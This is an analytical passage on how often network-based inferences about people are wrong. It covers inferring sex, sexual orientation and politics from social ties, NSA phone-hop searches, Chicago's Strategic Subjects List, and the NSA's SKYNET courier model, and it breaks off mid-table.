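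Amsterdam had two versions of the model with the same 15 features, and the differences between them show that the weighting of past cases affected who was wrongly flagged. Nobody tested a version with more or fewer features. Comparing Amsterdam with Rotterdam can't isolate the effect of the features either, because the two cities scored different people for different purposes. The comparison between the weighted and unweighted versions is also somewhat uncertain. For privacy reasons, Amsterdam ran the journalists' tests itself and returned only totals. It also couldn't exactly reproduce how it had originally split the data into training and test cases.

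## How often inferences from a person's connections are wrong

The Rotterdam and Danish models use information about housemates and relatives, who can affect how much benefit a person is owed. Other models use a person's connections to guess something the records don't contain, such as their politics, sexual orientation or membership of a secret group. These models can do far better than chance and still be wrong about most of the people they flag.

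### Friends and friends of friends

Guesses of this kind rely on homophily, the tendency of people to resemble their friends. This may happen because people choose friends like themselves, or because they meet more such people at school or work. A neighbour-vote classifier is the simplest way to exploit this tendency. To guess whether a student is a woman, it scores the student by the share of women among the friends whose sex is known. If no friend's sex is known, the score is the share of women among all the people whose sex is known.

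Altenburger and Ugander (2017), in *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender*, used Facebook friendships recorded at 97 American colleges in 2005. They hid some students' sex and predicted it from the rest of the network. The neighbour vote did poorly. At Amherst College, women made up 55 percent of women's friends and 49 percent of men's. This gap of 6 percentage points is small compared with the variation among students of the same sex. The study's estimates imply that their underlying preference for female friends had a standard deviation of about 10 points. By a rough calculation, even a neighbour vote with unlimited friends to count would have an AUC of only about 0.66.

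Friends of friends predicted sex considerably better. Altenburger and Ugander attribute this to monophily, their term for some people having friends mostly of one sex, whatever their own sex. Suppose half the students on a campus, men and women alike, have friends who are 80 percent women, and the other half have friends who are 80 percent men. Women and men then have the same number of female friends on average, so a neighbour vote is useless. But 80 percent of a woman's friends mostly befriend women. Women therefore make up 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent, of her friends' friends, compared with 32 percent of a man's.

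A student who leaves her sex off her profile can still reveal it through people she has never met. Sex is an easy trait to infer in one respect, because each sex makes up about half the population. Guesses about rare traits produce many more false positives.

### Sexual orientation from Facebook friends

For a class project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree analysed 4,080 Facebook profiles of the university's students and alumni, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Too much information’*. They published the work in 2009. Their classifier relied mainly on the share of a user's friends who identified themselves as gay men. On average, gay men had around seven times as many gay friends as straight men did, according to the website FlowingData.

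DaniWeb's *Does the Internet Know You're Gay?* reports that 1,544 of the men who stated their orientation were straight, 21 were bisexual and 33 were gay. The students then ran the program on men who had not stated it, including ten whom they privately knew to be gay. The program classified all ten correctly. The method worked less well for women.

Ten successes out of ten show that the program could find gay men, but ten is a small sample. A program that found only three-quarters of gay men would still get all ten right about one time in 18. These ten men may also have been unusually easy to identify, since men whose orientation other students knew may have had more openly gay friends.

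The check included only gay men, so it could not reveal false positives. If the program had wrongly flagged 5 percent of the 1,544 straight men, it would have flagged 77 of them, more than twice the number of gay men in the data. Even if it had also found all 33 gay men, its precision would have been 30 percent, ignoring the bisexual men. The students could not verify all their predictions, according to ABC News' *'Gaydar' on Facebook* (2009).

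### Why most contacts of a member are outsiders

Suppose 0.1 percent of people belong to a group, and a member's contacts are 20 times as likely to belong as people in general. Each contact then has a 2 percent chance of being a member, so 98 out of 100 contacts are outsiders. Contacts would have to be 500 times as likely to belong before half of them were members. The same arithmetic applies to the co-arrest links that helped put people on Chicago's list of those at risk of gun violence, and to phone data used to pick out militants.

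Knowing several members is much stronger evidence of membership than knowing one. In a hypothetical population of a million people, 1,000 are members and everyone has 100 contacts. On average, a member knows two other members, and an outsider knows about 0.1. The table assumes that the number of members a person knows follows a Poisson distribution, and that an agency judging one person knows whether each of the others is a member.

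| Member contacts needed for selection | Members selected | Outsiders selected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 865 | 93,300 | 0.9% |
| At least 2 | 594 | 4,500 | 12% |
| At least 3 | 323 | 146 | 69% |

Precision in the top row is below 2 percent because members tend to appear on several other members' contact lists, while most of the outsiders appear on only one. The method misses two-thirds of the members in the bottom row, even though its results there look impressive.

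That result depends on outsiders meeting each member independently, which is unrealistic. A member's sister may know several members because they visit the house. If each of the 1,000 members had two relatives or neighbours who knew at least three members, the bottom row would gain 2,000 outsiders and its precision would fall to 13 percent. A stricter rule removes people with a chance connection to the group but keeps members' relatives and neighbours.

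### Political leaning among ordinary users

Researchers often build classifiers on people whose traits are easy to establish. By 2013 several studies had reported accuracy above 90 percent in telling Republicans from Democrats on Twitter. Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, suspected that those results depended on who was in the data, mostly politicians and people who declared their politics in their profiles.

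In May 2012, they gathered tweets from three groups of American users: politicians, people who stated a political side in their profiles, and ordinary users who discussed politics without stating a side. They then trained and tested a standard classifier separately on each group. It relied mainly on a person's own words and hashtags, but also used some other information, such as how many accounts the person was connected to. The last column below shows how accurate it would be to assign everyone to the larger party, calculated from the number of users in each party.

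| Users | Number | Classifier's accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the larger party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 397 | 91% | 51% |
| People who stated a side | 1,837 | 84% | 53% |
| Ordinary users | 262 | 68% | 60% |

For ordinary users, all that data got about 21 more people right out of 262 than calling everyone a Democrat would have done.

Even this group was easier to classify than the public. Cohen and Ruths began with 10,000 users who stated no political side. Paid workers read up to ten political tweets by each user, who entered the dataset only if at least three of five workers agreed on a party. About 3 percent qualified. Many of the rest had said nothing political, and Cohen and Ruths thought it virtually impossible to label such people reliably. The workers may also have mislabeled some users, so some of the classifier's apparent errors may have been errors in the labels.

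Classifiers were less accurate when applied to a different group from the one they were trained on, with accuracy ranging from 54 to 72 percent across the six combinations. The paper's text gives 11 percent for a classifier trained on politicians and applied to ordinary users, but its table contradicts this. An accuracy of 11 percent in a choice between two parties would be useful, because reversing every answer would give 89 percent.

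The classifiers transferred badly because politicians and ordinary users wrote differently. Only 9 percent of the features that best separated Republican from Democratic politicians were also among the best for ordinary users. The two parties' topics also overlapped less among politicians (37 percent) than among ordinary users (61 percent).

Four years later, Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017) made a similar criticism in *Beyond Binary Labels*, writing that political prediction had so far succeeded only in separating publicly declared liberals from conservatives. They instead studied ideology on a seven-point scale.

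Cohen and Ruths suggested looking at whom ordinary users follow and how their contacts behave, because the users' own words reveal little. A reasonable wish for accuracy thus leads designers to use network features. As a result, a model may depend most on other people's behaviour when it classifies the people who have said the least about themselves.

### Predicting a person from their contacts' posts

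In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (2017), Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell estimated how much contacts' posts reveal about a person's future posts. They analyzed about 31 million posts from 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts each user mentioned most. They concluded that contacts' posts alone provide 95 percent of the predictive accuracy possible when the person's own posts are also used.

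They measured this by looking for repeated runs of words. For one contact, the estimate of a user's unpredictability is

*h* = *N* log₂ *M* / (Λ₁ + Λ₂ + … + Λ_N),

where *N* is the number of words the user wrote and *M* the number the contact wrote. Λᵢ is the length of the shortest run of words, starting at the user's *i*th word, that the contact had not already written. If the contact has often used the same phrases, the runs are long and *h* is low. When the researchers compared users with their own earlier posts instead, *h* was typically about 6.6 bits. That is as uncertain as choosing among 97 equally likely words, out of a typical vocabulary of about 5,000.

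They then used *h* to calculate the highest share of next words that any algorithm could guess correctly. With only a user's own past posts, this limit averaged about 53 percent. Using eight or nine contacts' posts instead gave a similar limit. Extrapolating to a very large number of contacts gave 60.8 percent, and adding the user's own posts raised this to 64.0 percent. The 95 percent in the headline result is 60.8 divided by 64.0.

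Much of that predictability comes from the English language and the news of the day. When the researchers replaced the contacts with random users, or the contacts' posts with random posts from the same hours, the limit still reached 51.2 percent. Real contacts raised it by 9.6 points above that baseline, and contacts combined with the user's own posts raised it by 12.8. By that comparison, contacts alone provide 75 percent of the gain from personal information.

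The study measured how predictable words are and did not test whether anyone could infer a trait, such as membership in a religious group. Its percentages are also upper limits that a real algorithm might not reach. Bagrow and colleagues suggest that someone could train a language model to imitate a user, then build a profile by checking how likely the model is to produce particular political statements. They argue that this could in principle work even for someone who has left the platform. Anyone building such profiles would still need to know how often they wrongly assign a view to someone, which cannot be calculated from a limit on word prediction.

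### How graph neural networks mix people's data

A neighbour vote counts one trait at a time. A graph neural network (GNN) can combine everything the data contain about a person and their contacts. It starts with a list of numbers describing each person. In each round, called a layer, it combines a person's list with those of their contacts:

new *h*ᵢ = φ(*h*ᵢ, average of *h*ⱼ over *i*'s contacts),

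where *h*ᵢ is person *i*'s list and φ is a function whose details the model learns in training. Some versions use a sum or another combination in place of the average. After two rounds, a person's list also reflects the contacts of their contacts, and the model makes its prediction from the result.

This mixing can reconstruct a trait that designers have left out. In the earlier Facebook example, 55 percent of women and 45 percent of men have a certain habit, so guessing a person's sex from that habit is right 55 percent of the time. If everyone has 100 contacts, 80 of them of their own sex, then on average 53 percent of a woman's contacts have the habit, compared with 47 percent of a man's. The gap has narrowed from 10 points to 6, but an average over 100 people varies much less than one person's yes or no, so a guess based on it is right about 73 percent of the time.

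A second round narrows the gap to 3.6 points, but the average covers thousands of people. If nobody's contacts overlapped, the guess would be right more than 99 percent of the time. In practice, people's contacts overlap a lot, so the improvement would be smaller.

*Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same process in general terms. Where connected people share a sensitive trait, repeated mixing can lead the model's numbers to encode that trait even if it was never an input. *FairProp* (2026) cites studies in which mixing amplified such patterns and made predictions about people, and about the links between them, unequal across groups. Researchers in this field usually propose a remedy, so they have a reason to choose settings where the problem is severe. A model can also encode a trait without using it. In Tschantz's terms, the mixing creates proxy capacity,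 and proxy use depends on whether the trait helps to predict the label.

Removing the trait from the inputs may not solve the problem, because each round of mixing in contacts' data can bring it back. *Towards Fair Graph Prompting* (2025) therefore filters the inputs and also corrects the numbers after every round. FairProp changes the mixing step to try to reduce bias in predictions about both people and links. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (2025) uses Pokec-n, a social network dataset, to compare three ways of altering the training data.

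Most corrections of this kind require data on the sensitive trait, which many organisations lack, as DUO did. They also aim at equality between groups. One common measure compares the share of each group that the model selects. Another makes the same comparison only among people who belong to the target. A model can do well on both and still fill its list with people who merely know a suspect, if those people come equally from both groups.

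### How many people are within two calls of one phone

Errors also depend on how far an investigator follows the connections. If everyone has 100 contacts and no contacts overlap, each of the first person's contacts adds 99 new people. Two steps therefore reach 10,000 people, and three reach about 990,000.

In real networks, the total can be lower or higher than this. Friends often know each other, which reduces it. But people's contacts tend to have more contacts than they do, which raises it. *The Anatomy of the Facebook Social Graph* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2011) found this pattern among Facebook users. If half the population has 50 contacts and the other half has 150, the average person has 100, but the average contact has 125 because the well-connected half appear on three times as many contact lists. The same study found that 99.91 percent of active Facebook users belonged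 to one connected network, so a search with no limit on its length would reach almost all of them.

The United States National Security Agency (NSA) could search the phone records of people linked to a suspicious number. Its analysts could originally follow three steps, or "hops", through five years of records, but the limit later became two hops and 18 months. Sample (2016), in *Even basic phone logs can reveal deeply personal information, researchers find*, reports that Jonathan Mayer and Patrick Mutchler of Stanford University collected the phone numbers, times and lengths of over 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts from 823 volunteers. They estimated from this data that one starting number would have given the NSA access to the records of tens of millions of people under the original rules.

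Under the newer rules, analysts could examine the records of an estimated 25,000 people, roughly, and possibly more, according to Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016). If a suspect had 50 accomplices and all of them were among those 25,000, they would make up 0.2 percent. The study did not measure how many of the 25,000 the NSA suspected of anything.

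Many of the links were also false ties between people who had nothing to do with each other. *MetaPhone* (Mayer and Mutchler, 2013) reported in an early analysis that only one pair among its hundreds of participants had ever called each other. Yet over 90 percent of the participants belonged to a single connected network. T-Mobile's voicemail number alone linked 17.5 percent of them. Others were connected because they had received Skype calls, verified a Google account by phone or heard from the same telemarketer. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *not so private metadata*, Mayer noted that any two people who have called FedEx are two hops apart.

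An analyst can remove very busy numbers, and the estimate of 25,000 presumably assumes that someone does, since T-Mobile had over 45 million subscribers. Court opinions in 2013 indicated that NSA staff could ignore these numbers, but not that they had to. Removing the busiest numbers would still leave local shops, schools and doctors' surgeries, which connect strangers in smaller groups. All these figures are also rough because the volunteers were not a representative sample of Americans.

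The researchers also tried to infer facts about the volunteers themselves, and identified 82 percent by name. By mapping the businesses the volunteers called, they got the home city right 57 percent of the time and came within 50 miles nearly 90 percent of the time. They checked their answers against Facebook pages, and Mutchler thought some of the misses came from pages that were out of date, so some inferences counted as wrong may have been right.

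The researchers gave no error rate for their most striking inferences. One volunteer had spoken at length to a cardiology centre and called a hotline for heart monitors, which makes a heart condition likely. Another had called a hardware store, a locksmith, a hydroponics supplier and a shop selling smoking accessories within three weeks. The researchers inferred that this person was about to grow cannabis, but someone growing vegetables indoors could have made most of the same calls.

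Records also miss real ties, such as meetings in person or calls on an unknown phone. *Non-robustness of diffusion estimates on networks with measurement error* (2024) examines how this affects forecasts of something spreading through a network, such as a disease or a rumour. With complete records, an analyst can identify everyone it could have reached so far. A few unrecorded ties can carry it beyond those people, and it then spreads from there too. Suppose the 10,000 people within two steps of the starting point have a million ties in total, and the records miss one in a thousand. Any of the 1,000 unrecorded ties could lead to someone the analyst has not counted. A search for members of a group could likewise include thousands of strangers linked by a voicemail number and still miss an accomplice who never used the phone.

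People can also end up in the data because of someone else's choice. *Detrimental Network Effects in Privacy* (2018) models the collection of one person's data along with that of their contacts, by an app or an authority. The model correctly estimated how many Facebook accounts the consultancy Cambridge Analytica observed in 2014, using only the distribution of friend counts. The number grows fast because each person who installs such an app also exposes their friends. If one person in a thousand installs it at random, someone with 100 friends has a 9.6 percent chance of being exposed, almost always because of a friend.

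### Using ties to estimate risk in a group

People who use network data can reply that they don't need to know whether a particular contact is a member. In the earlier example, contacts of members had a 2 percent chance of belonging to the group, 20 times the usual rate. If the group were people with an infectious disease, testing 100 contacts would find two cases on average, compared with 0.1 among 100 people chosen at random. Health workers would be right to start with the contacts, even though about 98 of them would not have the disease.

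Whether this reply succeeds depends on what happens to the other 98 of every 100 people. At a 2 percent risk, there are 49 non-members for every member, so an intervention is justified only if finding one member is worth 49 mistaken interventions. A free medical test or an offer of help that people can refuse could easily meet that standard, but an arrest could not.

Inferences about individuals can also be useful for estimating a total. Suppose a classifier recognises 68 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans in a city where 60 percent of people are Democrats. It will label 0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.32, or 53.6 percent, as Democrats. An analyst who knows the error rates can recover the true share:

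(0.536 − 0.32) / (0.68 − 0.32) = 0.6.

Although the classifier is wrong about nearly a third of the residents, the estimate for the city is correct apart from sampling error, provided the analyst knows the classifier's error rates in that city. If the classifier had been trained on a different kind of user and was right only 57 percent of the time here, it would label 51.4 percent of residents as Democrats, and the same correction would give 54 percent.

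## Chicago's list of people at risk of gun violence

Chicago's police used ties between people both to offer help and to look for suspects. In March 2013 the police department sent its district commanders the Strategic Subjects List, which named 426 people thought to be at high risk of gun violence. A team at the Illinois Institute of Technology had scored them based on their past arrests with people who later became homicide victims. The team built five more versions of the model before the department ended the programme in November 2019. By then the stated target had widened from future homicide victims to future victims and offenders in shootings, and almost 400,000 people had received a score.

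### Scoring people by their co-arrests

The model drew on research by the sociologist Andrew Papachristos and others into how the risk of violence follows social ties. According to *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (Hollywood, 2024), it was based on the finding that homicide victims tended to have been arrested together with other victims. This may be because a feud spreads from one person to his friends, for example, or because people who commit crimes together lead similarly dangerous lives. An officer who wants to protect someone needs to know which explanation is right, although a model can use the pattern whichever it is.

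*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) reports that version 1 had only two features, both network features. One counted first-degree links, meaning arrests together with someone who later became a homicide victim. The other counted second-degree links, which run through a third person. If police arrested Adam with Ben, and Ben with Carl, and someone later killed Carl, then Ben had a first-degree link and Adam had a second-degree link.

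The model counted links over the previous five years, gave recent ones more weight, and fitted a quadratic curve to the results. For a single count of links, *L*, such a curve has the form

risk = *a* + *bL* + *cL*².

Because of the squared term, each extra link adds more risk than the one before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 1, *b* is 2 and *c* is 3, and that the result is a multiple of the general public's risk. Someone with two links would have 17 times the usual risk, and someone with 20 links 1,241 times. Few people have that many links, so there is little data to check the top of the curve. The real model estimated that some people were thousands of times as likely as the general public to become homicide victims over two years. Saunders and colleagues attributed this mainly to the shape of the curve, and the developers capped the multiple at "500+".

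### How police settled the 426 names

The department planned to list the 20 highest scorers in each of its 22 districts, plus everyone at "500+", which would have produced at least 440 names. Instead, staff at its operations centre reviewed the scores alongside their own intelligence and left some high scorers off. The list also included people with lower scores in districts with few high-risk residents.

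The people on the final list had an average of 19 previous arrests and 41 contact cards, on which officers record encounters. People who had a link to a homicide victim but were not listed averaged 11 arrests and 12 cards. Neither arrests nor contact cards were features in the model. People with many co-arrests naturally have many arrests, but the staff's review may also have favoured people officers already knew well.

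Commanders received no specific instructions on how to use the names. Officers in some districts visited listed people at home, while others approached them if they saw them on the street. At a few of the department's performance meetings, senior officers suggested finding ways to detain listed people for longer. Only one district formally offered help, with letters and visits that warned people they were in danger.

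### What happened to the people on the list

Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation RAND followed the results for a year. The table covers the city's 405 homicides in that time. The rates are calculated from the study's counts because its text gives the second rate as both 0.4 percent and 0.036 percent.

| Group | People | Homicide victims | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 3 | 0.70% |
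| Linked to a homicide victim but not on the list | 17,754 | 64 | 0.36% |
| Arrested before, with no link | 855,527 | 253 | 0.03% |
| No arrest record | About 2 million | 85 | 0.004% |

Co-arrest links clearly helped predict who would be killed. Unlisted people with a link were 12 times as likely to become homicide victims as other people with an arrest record. It is much less clear that the list picked out the people with links who were most at risk. Only three people on the list were killed, so the true homicide rate for people like those on the list could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 2.1 percent.

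The scores also seem to have exaggerated the danger. They averaged 269 among the 426 listed people. If that meant 269 times the general public's risk, about 16 of them would have been homicide victims, rather than three. Listing everyone with a link would have covered 67 of the 405 victims instead of three, but the list would have included about 18,000 people, more than 99 percent of whom were not homicide victims that year.

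To find out whether being listed made a difference, Saunders and colleagues compared listed people with similar people who were not on the list. They estimated each person's probability of being listed, *p*, from age, arrests, links, score and other data, then gave each unlisted person a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*). Someone with a 50 percent chance of being listed had a weight of 1, and someone with a 10 percent chance had a weight of 1/9. This weighting reduced the 17,754 unlisted people to an effective sample of 273. The listed people still had higher scores and more second-degree links, so the researchers adjusted for both in a regression.

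People on the list and the people they were compared with did not differ significantly in their chance of becoming a homicide or shooting victim. The city's homicides fell after the list came out, but they had already been falling. The only significant difference was that listed people were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

That estimate is based on very few arrests. Police arrested nine of the 426 listed people for shootings (2.1 percent) and five of the 273 people in the matched group (1.8 percent), so most of the estimated difference apparently comes from the regression's adjustments. The researchers also tested five outcomes, which made it more likely that at least one result would be significant by chance.

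The department's explanation to the researchers was that, after a shooting, officers looked at the people on the list as possible suspects. Saunders and colleagues suggest that this may have helped officers solve shootings. But it also meant that police were using a list of likely victims as a list of suspects, although neither the model nor the names had changed.

The study did not follow the arrests to court. Jiao's undergraduate thesis, *Patrolling the Future* (2020), compared people living on either side of the boundary of District 15, where the department began its programme of warning visits. Those inside were 2.07 times as likely to be arrested and then found not guilty of every charge, with no increase in guilty verdicts. But Jiao did not have the list, and counted as eligible anyone with an earlier arrest for violence, weapons or drugs. Saunders and colleagues report that the district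 that made such visits had fewer than 5 percent of the listed people, or about 20. So few people could hardly have doubled the rate among everyone with such an arrest, so most of the difference probably had another cause.

### From homicide victims to a "party to violence"

Later versions predicted whether someone would become a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting, within 18 months. The offender part of the label came from arrests, so it could reflect differences in policing as well as in conduct. The score also combined likely victims with likely offenders, who may need very different treatment. A man who had been shot twice and a man who had been arrested twice for carrying a gun could get similar scores.

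The features changed as well. The Chicago Police Department's *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016) called RAND's findings outdated because the department was already using version 5. It said that a person's own recent record mattered much more than associations with homicide victims. It also called version 5 "more than 3 times as accurate" as version 1, but did not say how the department measured accuracy.

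The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists eight features for version 5:

- times the person was a shooting victim
- times the person was a victim of aggravated battery or assault
- arrests for violence
- arrests for illegal use of a weapon
- drug arrests
- the trend in the person's involvement in crime
- age at the latest arrest
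- gang affiliation

According to Saunders and colleagues, the developers reported in 2015 that 29 percent of the 400 highest scorers became involved in gun violence within 18 months. This figure is better compared with the 6.8 percent of people on version 1's list who became shooting victims or were arrested for a shooting within a year than with the 0.7 percent who became homicide victims. At the same pace, the 6.8 percent would be about 10 percent over 18 months, so the newer model may have been nearly three times as good, roughly as the department claimed. Using the homicide figure would suggest a fortyfold improvement, but most of that would come from counting more kinds of event over a longer period.

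Police could have produced some of that improvement by treating high scorers as suspects, since the resulting arrests would have counted as correct predictions. The comparison is also between the model's own top 400 and a list that police had edited. Nobody outside the project checked the claim, and the Inspector General found that neither the department nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 to 5.

### A score for almost everyone arrested

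By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score. According to the Inspector General, the model covered everyone police had arrested in the four years before the developers ran it, whether or not the offence was violent. Someone who had been shot but never arrested received no score, because the department assigned identifying numbers only to people it had arrested. The stated target included victims, but a fifth of the homicide victims in RAND's study had no arrest record and so would not have been scored.

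Many officers misunderstood what a score meant. The records listed 16.3 percent of people with scores as gang members. One district commander thought about 95 percent were gang members or their associates, and an intelligence officer thought all of them were gang members. Two commanders told the Inspector General they knew of no formal training on the model.

The department said it paid attention only to scores of 250 or more, on a scale up to 500. *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?* (Posadas, 2017) analysed data that the department released after a legal dispute with the *Chicago Sun-Times*. It found that 287,404 of 398,684 people, or 72 percent, scored above 250, far too many for about 12,000 officers to watch. Age accounted for roughly 89 percent of the variation in scores, so a high score often meant little more than that someone was young and had an arrest record. Posadas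 also reported that a third of the people had never been arrested, which contradicts the Inspector General, but the released data may have left out arrests for lesser offences.

An article in the AI Incident Database reports that police said three in four shooting victims in 2016 were on the list, which the article describes as having more than 1,000 names. But a *New York Times* analysis that Posadas cites found that the 1,400 people with the highest scores were involved in less than 20 percent of the city's gun violence that year. The police figure makes more sense if "the list" meant everyone with a score, but it is less impressive for a list that large. About 79 percent of the homicide victims in RAND's study had an arrest record, so listing everyone with one would have covered most victims without a model.

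Officers could look up scores regardless of their duties, and the Chicago Police Department shared some scores with the sheriff, the mayor's office and prosecutors. The department said it never used version 6 of the model in enforcement decisions. However, the Inspector General found that commanders may have used scores as one of ten criteria for an enhanced prosecution programme, which aimed to detain, convict and imprison repeat offenders. People who received a warning visit because of their score could also face harsher charges if police arrested them again.

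The scores counted arrests even when a court had acquitted the person or prosecutors had dropped the case. The department did not update the scores from August 2016 until January 2019. Because scores fell with age, the ones police were using by the end of that period probably overstated the risk of people who had stayed out of trouble.

### Growth without network features

Chicago's list grew because the police department scored everyone it had recently arrested and let all its officers see the results. Chains of contacts cannot explain the list's size, because Version 5 had no co-arrest features and still scored nearly 400,000 people.

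Dropping the links may even have made this easier. Version 1 could not distinguish among the 855,527 people who had an arrest record but no link, because both of its features were zero for all of them. Version 5 could rank them all because it used age and criminal record, which everyone with an arrest has.

If the department's account is right, the developers made the model more accurate by relying less on people's associations and more on each person's own record. The opposite happened in the insurance models. The evidence is weak, though, because the label changed too. Links to homicide victims may predict who will be killed better than they predict who will be arrested for a shooting. Nobody has published a comparison of the same model with and without the links, using the same label and the same number of names.

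Other researchers continued to find co-arrests useful. In *Early Identification of Violent Criminal Gang Members*, Shaabani, Aleali and colleagues (2015) combined measures of a person's position in a co-arrest network with other arrest data and reported high precision. One of them worked for the Chicago police. But their stated target was violent gang members, not people at risk of becoming victims.

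Version 6, which the department introduced in January 2019 as the Crime and Victimization Risk Model, used co-arrests again, but in a different way. Hollywood explains that it adjusted scores so that people linked to each other by many co-arrests had similar scores. The method, called a conditional random field, treats each person's risk as partly dependent on the risks of others. The adjustment could raise a man's score if his own record suggested a low risk but police had often arrested him with people at high risk.

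Such a man might not have been able to tell why. The department's data for version 6 listed co-arrest counts beside each person's result, but its breakdown of the result covered only six features of the person's own record, the same ones as in version 5 without gang affiliation and drug arrests. Yet fewer people had a result than before, 313,513 in March 2019. Version 6 placed each of them in one of five tiers, and the department estimated that people in the top tier had a 27 to 35 percent chance of involvement in a shooting or homicide within 18 months. By that estimate, about two-thirds or more of the people in the top tier would not be involved.

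RAND was supposed to evaluate version 6 too. According to Hollywood, the department stopped work on it before deciding what officers should do with the results, and asked RAND to study its real-time crime centres instead. *Real-Time Crime Centers in Chicago* (Agniel, Woods and colleagues, 2019) covers those centres, which help district staff monitor events and decide how to respond. Hollywood considers the risk models statistically valid but unsuitable for operations, because they mostly predicted victims, the reasons for a person's risk varied widely, and months or years passed between updates.

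### Searching the scores for racial proxies

The department said that no version of the list used race, or anything that might indirectly reveal it, such as a person's neighbourhood or which gang they belonged to. But version 5 did use whether someone was in any gang. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, used the released data to look for parts of the score that stood in for race.

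They adapted Datta and colleagues' earlier test of proxy use to models that add up weighted features. If a score is β₁*X*₁ + … + β*ₙXₙ*, then a component of it is

*P* = α₁β₁*X*₁ + … + α*ₙ*β*ₙXₙ*,

where each α lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much of that feature's contribution to include. The component's association with race is the square of their correlation. Its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the whole score. As in the original test, a proxy must reach a chosen level on both measures. Unlike Sharma's test, this one can catch features that reveal race mainly in combination.

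The researchers did not have the model, so they trained a linear regression to reproduce its scores for 290,085 Black and white people. The regression explained about 80 percent of the variation in the scores. This is hard to reconcile with Posadas's figure of 89 percent for age alone, unless the two analyses handled age or missing data differently. The researchers found only weak proxies. Among components with an association of at least 0.02, the most influential had an influence of 0.23. At an association of 0.05 (a correlation of about 0.22), the highest influence was below 0.01.

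Much of the proxy use came from gang membership, the feature most closely associated with race. When the researchers treated its use as justified, every remaining component had an association with race below 0.033. Police later said they had dropped gang membership because it was poor at predicting involvement in shootings. If so, they removed the model's strongest proxy for race out of concern for accuracy.

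The method can find strong proxies where they exist. Yeom and colleagues also trained a model to predict violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities from 90 social and economic variables. One component, which combined 58 of these variables, had an influence of 0.34 and an association of 0.85 with the communities' racial make-up. The best single variable had an association of only 0.73.

The Chicago result applies only to differences in scores among people whom police had already arrested. The Inspector General notes that the racial make-up of people with scores reflected that of arrests in the city, and the test could not detect bias in those arrests. The test also did not cover version 1. In RAND's data, 77 percent of the people on version 1's list were Black, almost the same as the 77.5 percent among unlisted people with a link. Choosing 426 names from the linked group therefore did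 not increase the proportion of Black people.

### Predicting victims in order to offer services

According to Posadas, Papachristos argued that the department had to decide whether to treat the people on its list as offenders or as potential victims. He thought such data was best used in public health, not policing. Two later projects in Chicago came closer to that approach.

Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, trained a separate model on police records of almost 644,000 people. It predicted only who would become a shooting victim, a label that depends less on where police make arrests than "party to violence" does. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, almost 17 percent became shooting victims within 18 months, 106 times the rate for the average Chicagoan, while about 415 did not.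 The model could still make predictions only for people with enough police contact, and Black male victims were more likely than other victims to have had it.

The UChicago Crime Lab's *SPRA Research Brief* (2021) describes a risk assessment for deciding whom to offer services. Its designers consulted community members and street outreach organisations. The designers argue that age and address alone miss important differences in risk, so the tool also uses detailed records of how people interact with each other and with the police.

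## SKYNET and Lavender: phone data used to pick out militants

Chicago's model could score only people with a police record. Almost everyone has a phone, so an intelligence agency with access to phone records can score people it knows nothing else about. The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried this in Pakistan with its SKYNET project. The Israeli military reportedly did something similar in Gaza with its Lavender system. Outsiders know about SKYNET mainly from leaked slides. The fullest account of Lavender comes from six anonymous intelligence officers, and the military denies much of it.

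### How SKYNET searched for couriers

The NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a presentation dated June 2012, describes an attempt to use bulk phone records to find couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The CIA had already used one courier's calling patterns to find Osama bin Laden's hiding place, according to The Intercept (2015), the news site that published the slides.

The analysts had only seven known examples, each a phone number paired with a SIM card's identity number. They searched about 55 million phones that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. The NSA counted phone identifiers rather than people, so someone with two SIM cards could appear twice.

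Each phone had 80 features describing how it moved and how its owner used it, such as the number of different cell sites it had connected to and the volume of incoming calls. The known couriers travelled more than typical users. The analysts were looking for "different people using phones in similar ways" rather than tracing calls outward from known suspects, so the model could flag someone who had never called a suspect.

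The wider project did use ties between people. A second presentation, also titled *SKYNET* (2015), lists questions such as who had travelled from Peshawar to Lahore and back in the past month, whom the traveller called on arrival, and who else was in the area. Analysts also looked for phones that only received calls, were often switched off, or frequently changed SIM cards. Other features recorded common contacts, people travelling together, and whether a phone was one or two calls away from a suspect. After finding a meeting place, analysts could look up the other phones there and repeat the search with those, so each new search could begin with people whose only link to a suspect was being in the same place. The courier model was one tool among several, and a person reviewed the resulting travel reports.

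### From 0.18 percent to 99,000 phones

To test the courier model, the analysts hid each of the seven pairs in turn, trained the model on the other six, and checked how highly it scored the hidden one. For comparison, they used 100,000 random Pakistani phones, which they assumed did not belong to couriers, a reasonable assumption when couriers are so rare.

Their first method averaged the known couriers' features and ranked other phones by how close they were to that average. In early tests, they could set the threshold so that the false positive rate and the share of couriers missed were both between 10 and 20 percent. The method did much worse when they compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan. They then tried a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

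The table shows the false positive rate at the threshold where each method missed half the known couriers. The fourth column multiplies that rate by 55 million. The last column shows how many phones the NSA was already monitoring among the 500 that scored highest in the full data.

| Method | Training examples | False positive rate | Equivalent number of phones | Top 500 already monitored |
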